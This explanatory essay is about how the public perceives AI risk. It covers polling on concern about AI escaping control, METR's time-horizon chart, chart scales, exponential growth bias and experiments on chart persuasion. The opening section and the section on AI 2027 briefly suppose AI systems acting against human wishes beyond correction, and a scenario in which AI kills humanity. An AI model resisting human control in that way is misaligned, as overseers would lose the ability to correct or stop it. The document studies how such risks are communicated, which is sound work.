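# How the Public Responds to Hypothetical AI Risk: Charts, Images and Symbols

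## What is being communicated, and what it means to move people

AI risk communication is the attempt to inform or persuade the public about harms that artificial intelligence may cause. Its materials include forecasts, growth curves, expert statements, news stories, films and photographs. Psychologists, political scientists and pollsters study whether people accept the claims, worry about them and act on them. Prominent scientists have warned that advanced AI could escape human control or even kill everyone, and large shares of the public tell pollsters that this worries them. Much of the recent interest comes from wanting to know why these warnings have not produced a mass movement.

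A hypothetical risk is a possible harm that has not yet happened, so no past frequency shows how likely it is. The term leaves open whether the probability is high or low. One example is loss of control over advanced AI, in which AI systems act against human wishes and nobody can stop or correct them. The risk of dying in a car accident, by contrast, can be estimated from past deaths. Around 40,000 people die on American roads each year out of some 340 million residents, or roughly one in 8,500. An insurer can break that figure down by age, vehicle and mileage, and next year's total will probably be close to this year's.

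Estimates of the risk rest on judgment rather than an observed frequency, and they vary widely. Morris (2026), in *VET*, a framework for sorting public claims about AI, reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the chance of doom near 100%. Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist and Nobel laureate, has given figures of 10%, 20% and 50% in interviews. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a September 2026 survey of national-security practitioners by the Institute for Security and Technology, found that 33% expected AI to operate beyond human control, with no way to regain it, within ten years.

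### The communicators and their aims

Safety campaigners want governments to restrict or halt the most dangerous AI development. In the campaigners' best-known text, a single sentence published in 2023, the Center for AI Safety called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The campaigners disagree about tactics. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) accepts that the extinction risk is real but recommends that campaigns talk about jobs and children instead. Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that uses media and polling to build public demand for AI policy, so the paper's figures come from people with a declared stake in mobilizing the public.

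AI companies need customers, investors and tolerable regulation. They tell an optimistic story in which very powerful AI arrives soon and does enormous good. Morris gives two essays as examples, "The Gentle Singularity" by Sam Altman of OpenAI and "Machines of Loving Grace" by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Both men also signed the extinction statement, so a good part of the hope about AI and some of the alarm come from the same companies. Trippenbach and colleagues add that several new super PACs, which are American political spending committees, aim to elect legislators inclined to avoid AI regulation.

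AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power*, which focuses on present harms, argues that nobody can hold the AI industry accountable to the public without confronting the power of the large technology firms. Morris also wants attention paid to current problems, but with less fear. Morris argues that doom stories can lead people to overestimate very unlikely events, reject safe and useful applications, and neglect what AI may do to their health, relationships or education.

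Governments both promote and regulate AI, often at the same time. Britain hosted the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety in 2023. Trippenbach and colleagues read the Trump administration's AI Action Plan as a policy of acceleration.

All these communicators frame issues, which means they choose which aspect to present first or most, and this can change how people judge an issue. The same language model can be described as a patient tutor, a threat to office jobs or an early step toward a machine that nobody can switch off, and each description may be defensible.

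### Belief, concern, issue salience and action

A pollster asks Ruth, an invented respondent, whether AI that is smarter than people could slip out of human control. Ruth says yes, which is a belief, or something she thinks is true. When the pollster asks how much this worries her, she answers "somewhat", which is her level of concern. She then ranks AI twelfth on a list of national problems, well below prices and crime. Her ranking is a measure of issue salience, or how high people rank an issue among the problems facing their country. Ruth scores zero on action because she has signed no petition, written to no politician and attended no meeting over the past year.

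Four pollsters could interview Ruth on the same afternoon and accurately report four different things about her. Even when they measure only concern, the result depends largely on which answers they count as concerned. In Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans*, a survey of 1,509 American adults from the summer of 2025, 69% were concerned about AI dominating humans. That total includes the 28% who chose "somewhat concerned", as Ruth would. She would not be counted among the 41% who were "very" or "extremely" concerned.

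Belief and concern also differ. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, which pools questions from many surveys, shows 49% of respondents concerned about extinction or catastrophe from AI, but only 28% agreeing that an extinction risk from AI exists. The two sets of questions cover different countries, so the gap is approximate. It is not irrational, since many people worry about a house fire without expecting one.

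Salience matters mainly because of how politicians respond to it. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that when the public ranks an issue low, elites and institutions settle the policy, whatever majorities say they would prefer. Politicians themselves also show something like Ruth's pattern. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay by a safety campaigner, counts 40 members of the US Congress, about 7% of the total, who have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, and roughly three who push for safety even when it does them some harm. The tally and the grading are the campaigner's own, but the difference between the two counts is large.

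People can also act on a different concern from the one a campaigner has in mind. According to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026), 42% of British adults deliberately limit how much AI they use. Their most common reason is privacy and security, followed by a preference for their current way of working, so a campaigner against superintelligence could not assume that they share the campaign's concern.

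### How an experiment measures an effect

A poll can describe Ruth but cannot show what made her that way. If people who have read about AI takeover are more worried than others, the reading may have worried them, or worried people may seek out such reading. Random assignment deals with this problem by letting chance decide who sees which message. This makes the groups alike on average at the start, so a later difference between them must come from the message or from luck. *Study Report*, an October 2025 study by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, used this method to study AI concerns. In it, 200 Americans saw short definitions of each concern and 203 saw full descriptions. A gap in worry between those groups would come from the amount of explanation or from chance.

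To see how researchers report such results, suppose 1,000 adults take part in a study. Half read an article on loss of control over AI and half read one on birdwatching. Everyone then rates their concern about AI from 0 to 10 and gets the chance to sign a petition.

| Outcome | Birdwatching article (500) | AI article (500) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | 150 people, 30% | 170 people, 34% | 4 percentage points |
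| Average concern, 0 to 10 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 points on the scale |

The effect on action is four percentage points, or four extra signatures for every hundred readers. A press officer could truthfully call the rise from 30% to 34% a 13% increase, which sounds much bigger. The groups, at 500 people each, are also small enough for chance to matter. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary if the experiment were repeated many times, is √(0.30 × 0.70 / 500 + 0.34 × 0.66 / 500), or about 2.9 points. The usual 95% range is about two standard errors either way, so the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from minus 2 to plus 10 points. With 5,000 people in each group, the range would shrink to roughly 2 to 6.

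A half-point difference in concern is hard to interpret without knowing how much people's answers vary. A standardized effect size divides the difference by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual answers. If that spread is 2.5 points, the effect is (5.5 − 5.0) / 2.5 = 0.2. Researchers can then compare this result with one from a study that used a five-point scale. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With an effect of 0.2, a randomly chosen reader of the AI article would report more concern than a randomly chosen reader of the birdwatching article about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

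The 95% range for the standardized effect on concern is about 0.08 to 0.32, which excludes zero. The experiment therefore detected a rise in concern but left the effect on action uncertain. Reporting only that the article "worked" would hide this difference.

### What recent polls report

Pew Research Center (2025) found that half of U.S. adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Pew's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* found that 57% rated the risks to society as high, while 25% rated the benefits as high.

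Whether Americans have become more negative about AI depends on the starting year. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39% of Americans think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025 but almost unchanged from 40% in 2023. Adults under 30 are the exception, with a rise from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026.

Americans see AI as a greater risk to society than to themselves. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. They found that 48.6% placed the risk to society in the top two of five categories, while 24.1% placed the risk to themselves there. Democrats (48.7%) and Republicans (47.0%) were almost equally likely to rate the risk to society that high, which is unusual for a contested American issue.

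British opinion has moved less. King's College London found that 52% of adults saw more risks than benefits in AI in June 2026, up from 48% in October 2023. Britain is still closer to the United States than to continental Europe. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* reports that 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons say AI already harms society, compared with 35% in continental Europe.

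How much concern people express about extinction and loss of control depends heavily on the wording of the question. In Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI*, 85% of respondents were concerned about losing human oversight of AI. When the same survey asked them about AI dominating humans, a stronger wording, the share concerned was 16 points lower. When Rethink Priorities, a research organization, asked British adults to name extinction risks, only 9% named AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear weapons. Many people agree that the danger is worrying when somebody mentions it, but far fewer bring it up themselves.

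### Did concern about loss of control collapse?

Accounts of the trend in concern about loss of control conflict. An online post says Seismic found that this concern fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, some of whom are at Seismic, say it has held steady at around 60%.

Seismic's survey cannot have measured a two-year fall, because it was conducted in a single round in June 2025, with about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), which announced the results, reports no trend on loss of control. It does include a figure of 67%, but for the share of parents who would worry if their child developed a romantic relationship with an AI. The stray number may have come from there, but that is a guess.

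Readers can also go wrong by treating different survey questions as if they measured the same thing. *AI väntas förvärra nästan allt*, by the Swedish think tank Futurion, reran the Seismic survey with 2,013 Swedes in March 2026. It includes two questions that a hurried reader could both label "loss of control". One asks how worried people are about AI pursuing its own goals, in conflict with human goals or values. The other asks whether they agree that if we create AI models smarter than ourselves, we will inevitably lose control of them, and three in five Swedes agreed. Because the first question measures concern and the second measures belief, a difference between their results would not be evidence of change over time.

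The data are also too weak to show that concern is "holding steady." Trippenbach and colleagues base this claim on a 2023 British government poll and Seismic's 2025 survey of five countries. The two polls covered different populations, so their similar results are weak evidence that concern stayed flat. There is better evidence for the level of concern. Ready Research's pooled figure for concern about superintelligence and loss of control, from 12 questions in 10 countries, is 61.6%. The reported collapse should be disregarded, and the true trend is unknown.

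### Where AI ranks among national problems

Seismic's respondents ranked AI near the bottom of a list of problems, though many expected it to worsen the problems ranked above it. In Sweden nine months later, AI ranked 15th of 19, behind war, crime, mental health and the economy.

There are signs that AI is rising in rankings of public issues. GZERO Media (2026) reported on a June 2026 poll by the research firm Public First, covering the United States and Britain among other countries, in which AI ranked ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry. *UK Compass*, a study with a survey of 2,774 British adults, describes views on AI as increasingly shaping how people vote. Part of the apparent rise may come from the lists of issues used in polls, since an issue's rank depends on what else the pollster includes. Futurion's result does not show whether there has been a rise,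 because there is no earlier Swedish figure to compare it with.

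## How people read a steep curve

The argument that very powerful AI is close relies heavily on charts of rapid growth. To form an opinion from one, a reader has to read the marks and axes, understand the quantity they represent, extend the trend into the future and decide what it means for their own life. Suppose a friend sends Ruth, the invented survey respondent, the most widely shared chart of AI progress. She can make a mistake at any of these steps, and an early mistake will distort every later step.

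### METR's time-horizon chart

The chart comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. Each dot is a model, with its release date on the horizontal axis and its time horizon on the vertical axis. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled human takes to do it.

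METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how a time horizon is calculated. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs the AI model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which that curve crosses 50%. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is much shorter.

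METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gave OpenAI's o3 model a horizon of about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time at four months. In May 2026 METR reported a horizon of about 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that METR's tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. The model's horizon at 80% success was about four hours.

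Estimates for newer models are therefore less direct. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, who used a different capability index to infer a horizon of 30 to 40 hours for the strongest models available. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled that update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, which is a fair summary of the problem.

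The METR chart's best-documented followers are specialists and investors. *How do you measure an AI boom?*, an April 2026 article carried by The Indian Express and The Star, describes researchers, Wall Street investors and industry watchers studying every update. Fox writes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that the International AI Safety Report relies on the chart as a key reference. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called it many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal. Witkin thinks this is a pity, arguing that the tasks are unrealistic and the human sample is small and biased.

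### Linear and logarithmic axes

Equal distances stand for equal amounts on a linear axis and for equal multiples on a logarithmic one. *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support for Confinement* (Sevi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a logarithmic axis where the distance from 10 to 100 is the same as the distance from 100 to 1,000. Steady exponential growth, which multiplies a quantity by the same factor in each period, appears as an ever steeper curve on a linear axis and a straight line on a logarithmic one.

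METR's familiar chart uses a logarithmic scale. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists values for five models, and drawing them on paper twice shows how much the scale matters. The linear version below allows one centimetre per hour. The logarithmic version starts at 30 seconds and allows one centimetre per doubling.

| Model | Time horizon | Height, linear | Height, logarithmic |
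|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds | 0.01 cm | 0 cm |
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | 0.07 cm | 3.0 cm |
| o1 | 40 minutes | 0.7 cm | 6.3 cm |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours | 3 cm | 8.5 cm |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 12 cm | 10.5 cm |

In the linear drawing, three of the five models lie within a centimetre of the bottom, and then the line rises steeply. Someone who saw only the logarithmic drawing might think that progress had been fastest at the beginning. A logarithmic axis also makes uncertainty look smaller. METR's 95% range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 spans less than four centimetres of the logarithmic drawing and 61 centimetres of the linear one.

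Values between two labels are also harder to read on a logarithmic scale, where the point halfway between 1 hour and 16 hours is 4 hours, not 8.5. *Is my visualization better than yours?*, a 2023 Lithuanian experiment on growth charts, used small unlabelled tick marks between the main labels, which its designers considered especially important on the logarithmic version.

The best evidence on how well ordinary readers understand steep curves comes from the Covid-19 pandemic, when newspapers used both linear and logarithmic axes for the same deaths. In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 2,074 Americans to a linear or a logarithmic graph of total US deaths. They asked in which of two six-day periods deaths had increased more. The regression results imply that about 84% of the linear group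 answered correctly, against 41% of the logarithmic group. Guessing would have been right about half the time. The gap was wider for an imaginary disease, which nobody could have read about in the news, at roughly 92% against 10%.

The mistake probably comes from reading a logarithmic scale as if it were linear. A line on a logarithmic scale flattens when the percentage growth rate falls, which can happen while the number of new deaths is still rising. Readers then pick the earlier, steeper stretch as the one with more new deaths.

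It is less clear whether the misreading changes opinions. Romano and colleagues report that the linear group worried more about the health crisis and wanted businesses closed for longer, although it supported closure itself less strongly. But a simple comparison of the groups showed no detectable difference on any of the four policy questions. Differences appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other answers, including answers to the comprehension questions, which the choice of axis had affected. Adjusting for those answers can produce differences that the graph did not cause. Sevi and colleagues found that the axis made no difference to Canadians' support for confinement. A large effect on comprehension is compatible with little or no effect on policy views, so the two studies do not necessarily conflict, although their titles suggest they do.

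Some of the trouble comes from readers' limited graph literacy rather than the axis. Graph literacy is the ability to get information out of a chart, from reading a single value to comparing values and projecting a trend. Mirta Galesic and Rocio Garcia-Retamero, who developed a test of it, found in 2011 that about a third of people in Germany and the United States had both low graph literacy and low numeracy. Their later eye-tracking work with Yasmina Okan suggests that people with low graph literacy go by the overall shape and pay less attention to labels and scales. That habit works on a simple bar chart, but on METR's chart Ruth would see a gently rising line and not realize that the top value is more than a thousand times the bottom one. Romano and colleagues cite studies in which experts also misread logarithmic graphs, so training does not fully solve the problem.

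### What the quantity means

Someone who reads "12 hours" correctly off the axis may well conclude, wrongly, that the AI can work alone for 12 hours. The figure measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, and AI agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

Published accounts also make this mistake. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, presents the chart as a measure of how long AI can work before it starts making mistakes. But by definition, a model fails about half the time at its 50% horizon. The British station Coast FM, in *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), told its audience that AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. The length of the tasks was doubling, which doesn't necessarily mean that AI was becoming twice as capable.

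Difficulty for AI rises unevenly with the time a task takes people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on a logarithmic axis.

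The 50% success rate is also an average over very different tasks. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% standard leaves out reliability, which he regards as the central weakness of current AI. This is a fair warning to readers, but it does not remove the trend, because METR finds a very similar one at 80%.

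Ruth would also need to know which work the chart covers. The original tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check the answers. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours without an experienced employee's knowledge. The November update included work that calls for more judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, though newer models came closer to the required standard than models from a year earlier.

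A reader of METR's time horizon chart should probably trust the slope more than the height of any dot. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with more uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in those human times, as large as the spread between individual people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

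### Exponential growth bias

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how large a quantity becomes when it keeps multiplying. *Mathematical modelling of exponential growth as a rich learning environment* includes a puzzle about algae that double in area every day and cover a pond after 60 days. They cover half of it on day 59, which surprises many people. On day 55 they cover only 3%, and a visitor might reasonably see no problem.

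Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria established the bias experimentally in *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975). They asked people to continue rising series of numbers and graphs by intuition. Often, two thirds of participants gave answers below a tenth of the correct value. In 1978, Wagenaar and Han Timmers found that showing more data points did not help. Later researchers still found the bias when they paid participants for accuracy and when they tested people with mathematical training. People who consistently treat exponential growth as linear also tend to be especially confident in their forecasts.

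The economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman studied the bias in household finance in 2009. A formula associated with their work is:

perceived growth = (1 + g)^((1 − θ)t)

Here g is the growth rate per period, t is the number of periods and θ (theta) is the strength of the bias. A reader with θ = 0 compounds correctly, while one with θ = 1 expects no growth because the exponent is zero. Values in between have the same effect as counting too few periods.

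A hypothetical quantity that doubles every four months grows by 100% per period, so g = 1. Over two years, or six periods, it grows 2^6 = 64-fold. A reader with θ = 0.5 expects 2^3 = 8-fold growth. A reader who sees the quantity go from 1 to 2 and assumes it will keep adding 1 each period expects 7-fold growth.

| Months from now | Correct | θ = 0.5 | Adds the first step each time |
|---|---|---|---|
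| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 12 | 8 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 24 | 64 | 8 | 7 |
| 48 | 4,096 | 64 | 13 |

If a time horizon starts at one hour and doubles every four months, it reaches eight working days after two years, but both biased readers expect about one working day. The reader who adds an hour every four months is exactly right after the first doubling, so early experience will not reveal the error.

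All of this assumes the doubling continues. A reader who compounds correctly but uses METR's older doubling time of seven months gets an 11-fold rise in two years, much closer to the biased answers than to 64. A low forecast may therefore come from poor intuition about compounding or from a different view of the trend.

People who calculate compound growth correctly can still underestimate its pace. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) describes forecasting in January that the longest horizon would rise from about five hours to 24 by the end of the year. Cotra had used the historical doubling time, with some allowance for acceleration. Within two months METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra, who now works at METR, judged the forecast much too low.

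### Can the bias be corrected?

Wagenaar and Sagaria found that explaining exponential growth to people did not improve their answers. Covid-19 gave researchers a reason to try again. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three studies run that March with Americans recruited online. In the first, participants guessed the number of US cases on each of the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did.

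In the second study, half the participants received three sentences of instruction saying that people wrongly imagine steady growth and that US cases were doubling every three days. This group estimated the curve more accurately and showed more support for social distancing. Because the instruction included an alarming fact, it is hard to tell whether the better arithmetic or the fact changed their views.

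The third study avoids that difficulty because everyone learned the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time. Some participants guessed the total 15 days ahead directly. Others first guessed four intermediate totals, three days apart. Their final estimates were 173% higher, and they supported distancing and a lockdown more. The p values for the effect on support were 0.019 in the second study and 0.024 in the third. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for either result, though neither is overwhelming, and p values do not measure how much support changed.

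A study in Germany, *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, also reduced the bias with short educational prompts and raised approval of restrictions. Lammers and colleagues suggest that their instructions worked, unlike earlier ones, because the virus was personally relevant and constantly in the news. If so, the method may work less well for a danger that most people rarely think about.

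Another remedy is to draw the curve on a logarithmic axis. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, a 2021 experiment, found that people predicted growth of around 31% per period more easily on such an axis, where they only had to continue a straight line. Romano and colleagues found that their logarithmic group made worse predictions, but their participants had to extend a real epidemic curve that was already bending, and that group's predictions were too high on average. So a logarithmic axis can help people extend a steady trend but still be a poor way to show how much something has grown.

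Correcting the bias can lead people to overestimate growth once it slows. A quantity that doubles every three days grows about fivefold in a week. In the week of 18 to 25 April 2020, total US COVID-19 deaths rose 39%, from 39,014 to 54,256. These figures count deaths rather than cases, and restrictions had slowed the spread, but a reader who had learned in March to expect continued doubling would have badly overestimated growth a month later.

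METR is cautious about extrapolating far ahead. In a January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons, it called speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught", because most human projects of that length involve working with other people and METR's tasks do not.

### From the curve to a judgment: AI 2027

A reader who has understood METR's chart and extended it correctly still has to decide whether to be worried. Neither axis measures harm, and The Star's version of the article points out that the chart does not measure how many jobs AI can displace or how likely an AI takeover is. Optimists nevertheless take it as proof that machines will soon match skilled humans, and people worried about safety take it as evidence of approaching catastrophe. To conclude from longer software tasks that AI is dangerous, Ruth would need to accept further claims, such as that AI will take over AI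 research and that humans will then fail to control the result.

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, presents those claims as a story. It follows a fictional company month by month as its AI systems speed up AI research, and it has two endings, one in which AI kills humanity. Its forecast uses task lengths like METR's. According to Naam, the original fast-takeoff scenario had AI completing software tasks several months long by late 2026 and more than a year long by the end of 2027.

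Trippenbach and colleagues argue that exponential growth bias weakens the scenario's effect on the public. They say people lack an intuitive sense of the growth it describes, so the story "feels" unrealistic and they dismiss it. They infer this from general research on the bias, including Wagenaar and Sagaria's experiments, and none of it concerns AI forecasts. No published experiment appears to have measured the bias in people reading such a forecast.

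The inference is plausible for a bare chart but weaker for *AI 2027*. The experiments test people who must work out future values themselves, whereas the scenario describes the growth one stage at a time, somewhat like the intermediate guesses in Lammers and colleagues' study. A reader who finds the story unrealistic may understand the growth but not believe it will happen.

Informed people disagree about that too. Naam reports that AI can do real work inside the companies with 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, figures that include Naam's own adjustment. On that basis, the original scenario overstated task lengths more than a hundredfold. The commentator Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, and puts this several months ahead of the scenario's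 timeline. Both could be right, because Naam is comparing the length of everyday tasks and Zvi is comparing the pace of research.

An experiment could fairly easily separate poor intuition about compounding from disagreement with the forecast. Researchers would show people METR's chart up to a certain date, then ask what value it would reach in two years if the doubling continued and what value they actually expect. People who answered the first question too low would be showing the bias. If they answered it correctly but gave a low answer to the second, they would be showing doubt about the forecast, which a lesson in compounding would do little to change.

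## What charts change: beliefs, attitudes and behavior

People can understand a chart correctly and still not care about what it shows. Psychologists who study persuasion distinguish beliefs from attitudes, which are overall judgments for or against something. For example, a reader could learn from METR's chart that AI models complete longer tasks than they did a year ago and still feel as relaxed about AI as before.

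Charts can change ordinary people's factual beliefs, but they are less likely to change firmly held attitudes. There is much less evidence about behavior. The experiments used charts about war, jobs, medicine, climate change and similar topics, so their results may not all apply to AI.

### Correcting a factual belief

Nyhan and Reifler (2017), in *The roles of information deficits and identity threat*, tested graphs of facts that some Americans had political reasons to dislike. In October 2008, they showed part of a sample of 1,000 people a line graph of insurgent attacks in Iraq, which had fallen sharply after President Bush sent more troops. A control group read about the extra troops but not about the fall in attacks. Everyone was then asked whether attacks had risen or fallen. People who wanted American forces to withdraw had the most reason to resist the fact that attacks had fallen.

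The second experiment, in February 2011, showed some participants a graph of American jobs rising from 129.3 million to 130.3 million over a year. The graph corrected beliefs even among people who disapproved of President Obama's handling of the economy. Among disapprovers who also named the economy as the country's most important issue, 93% of those who didn't see the graph wrongly thought that jobs had fallen or stayed level. The reported results imply that only about 20% of those who saw it thought so.

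About 350 Republicans took part in the third experiment that summer. Some saw a graph of global temperatures since 1940. The table shows the estimated share of people who held a mistaken belief in the first and third experiments.

| Mistaken belief | Respondents | No graph | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks in Iraq did not fall | Supporters of withdrawal | 56% | 33% |
| Global temperatures did not rise | Strong Republicans | 35% | 12% |
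| Global temperatures did not rise | Other Republicans | 49% | 10% |
| Global warming is an unproven theory | Strong Republicans | 50% | 48% |
| Global warming is an unproven theory | Other Republicans | 65% | 41% |

Other participants in the third experiment read a paragraph describing the same temperature data. The paragraph had no significant effect, and the graph clearly corrected beliefs about temperature better. However, Nyhan and Reifler found no measurable difference between the graph and the paragraph in their effect on whether people believed global warming is real. Strong Republicans who saw the graph accepted that temperatures had risen but hardly changed their minds about global warming. Other Republicans did change their minds, although the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

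People saw the graph and answered in the same sitting, so the results measure what they took in, and perhaps what they were willing to repeat, but not what they would believe a month later.

Ignorance was only part of the reason people were wrong about Iraq. Some participants first wrote about a value that mattered to them and a time when it had made them feel good about themselves. Among supporters of withdrawal who saw no graph, this exercise cut the share who held the mistaken belief from 56% to 40%. Some of them may have half known that attacks had fallen and disliked admitting it. This explanation is tentative, because the exercise did not reliably make people more receptive to the graphs.

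For AI, these results suggest that a line graph can teach people that the technology is improving if they can read its axis. Partisan resistance may also be weaker, since Democrats and Republicans rate AI's risk to society almost equally. It is harder for a graph to convince people that a capable system could escape human control because, as with the wider question about global warming, they have to accept much that the line does not show.

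### Do people believe charts because they look scientific?

A graph might also persuade people merely because it looks scientific. Tal and Wansink (2014) reported this effect in *Blinded with science*. They gave about 60 Americans a paragraph on a drug that cut the share of people catching a cold from 87% to 47%. About half also saw a bar chart of the same two numbers. Of the people who saw the chart, 28 of 29 said that the drug really reduced illness, compared with 21 of 31 who read only the paragraph.

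The finding spread well beyond advertising, its original subject. *The Challenging Power of Data Visualization for Human Rights Advocacy* (Emerson, Satterthwaite and Pandey) cites it as evidence that charts can make a human rights message more persuasive by making it seem scientific.

Dragicevic and Jansen, in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, suspected that the bars may simply have helped people understand how well the drug worked. Tal and Wansink had tried to rule this out in a second experiment by asking participants, half an hour later, for the percentage by which the drug reduced illness. But the answer was 20%, the only round number in the text, which participants could have remembered without understanding it.

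Dragicevic and Jansen ran four replications with 623 people in total and used a better test of understanding. Participants imagined 20 people who would all catch a cold without the drug and estimated how many would still catch one after taking it. With the first set of numbers, the correct answer is 47/87 × 20, or about 11.

In the first replication, 90% of people without the chart believed that the drug worked, against 87% of people with it. The chart helped people understand the drug's effect, cutting their average error by about a third. The next three replications used Tal and Wansink's second set of numbers, with a smaller drug effect, and gave the no-chart group the figures as numerals. None found a clear gain in understanding. In the last, with American participants, people who saw the chart were less convinced than people who did not. Dragicevic and Jansen could not explain this,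 but they speculate that the label "Control" under one bar reminded people that the numbers came from a clinical trial and deserved some caution.

Taken together, the four replications, which used much larger samples than the original studies, indicate that the chart probably helped understanding a little and very likely made people slightly less convinced. Cornell University, Wansink's employer, concluded in 2018 that he had committed academic misconduct in research, including misreporting data, which is another reason not to rely on the original result. Campaigners and companies selling a product should not expect a chart to lend authority to a weak claim about AI.

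### Attitudes and strong prior views

In 2014, Anshul Vikram Pandey and colleagues at New York University tested whether charts change attitudes more than tables of the same data. Fratamico (2014) describes the procedure in *The Persuasive Power of Data Visualization*, a summary for a university course. The researchers recruited 720 Americans online. Participants rated their agreement with a statement about corporate taxes, video games or imprisonment, such as "Lowering federal corporate income tax rate creates jobs", on a scale from −3 to 3. They then read an argument for the statement, with the evidence in either charts or tables, and rated their agreement again.

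Charts were more persuasive than tables among people without a strong opinion, by roughly 8% according to Fratamico, but tables worked better among people who already disagreed with the statement. The reason is unclear. Opponents may find it easier to dismiss a chart that seems designed to win them over than a table that leaves them to find the pattern themselves, but the experiment did not test this.

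Some of the evidence was also poor. One argument that violent video games are harmless was that game sales quadrupled between 1995 and 2008 while juvenile crime fell, but crime could have fallen for many other reasons. The experiment therefore shows that a chart can help persuade people of a conclusion that its data do not establish, and METR's chart could be used in the same way.

Markant, Rogha and colleagues (2023), in *When do data visualizations persuade?*, measured beliefs and attitudes in the same people. They showed 331 adults six scatterplots about Covid-19 vaccination and six about labor unions. Each dot in a scatterplot represents one case, here usually an American state, and its position shows two quantities, such as the vaccination rate and the death rate. Before and after each plot, participants tilted a line to show how they thought the two quantities were related. Before and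 after each set of six, they marked how strongly they favored or opposed policies that encourage vaccination or union membership.

Beliefs moved clearly toward the data. If participants had no strong attitude and were wrong about a relationship, their beliefs typically moved most of the way to the line in the plot. People with strong attitudes changed their beliefs less. When a plot linked higher vaccination rates to fewer deaths, the beliefs of vaccination opponents changed only slightly.

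Average attitudes barely changed. On a scale whose strongest positions scored 4, the average change was −0.002 for vaccination and 0.032 for unions. These results are stronger evidence than a mere failure to detect a change, which often happens because a sample is too small. Markant and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit a change with how well they fit no change. The ratio was about 500 to 1 in favor of no change for vaccination and 40 to 1 for unions.

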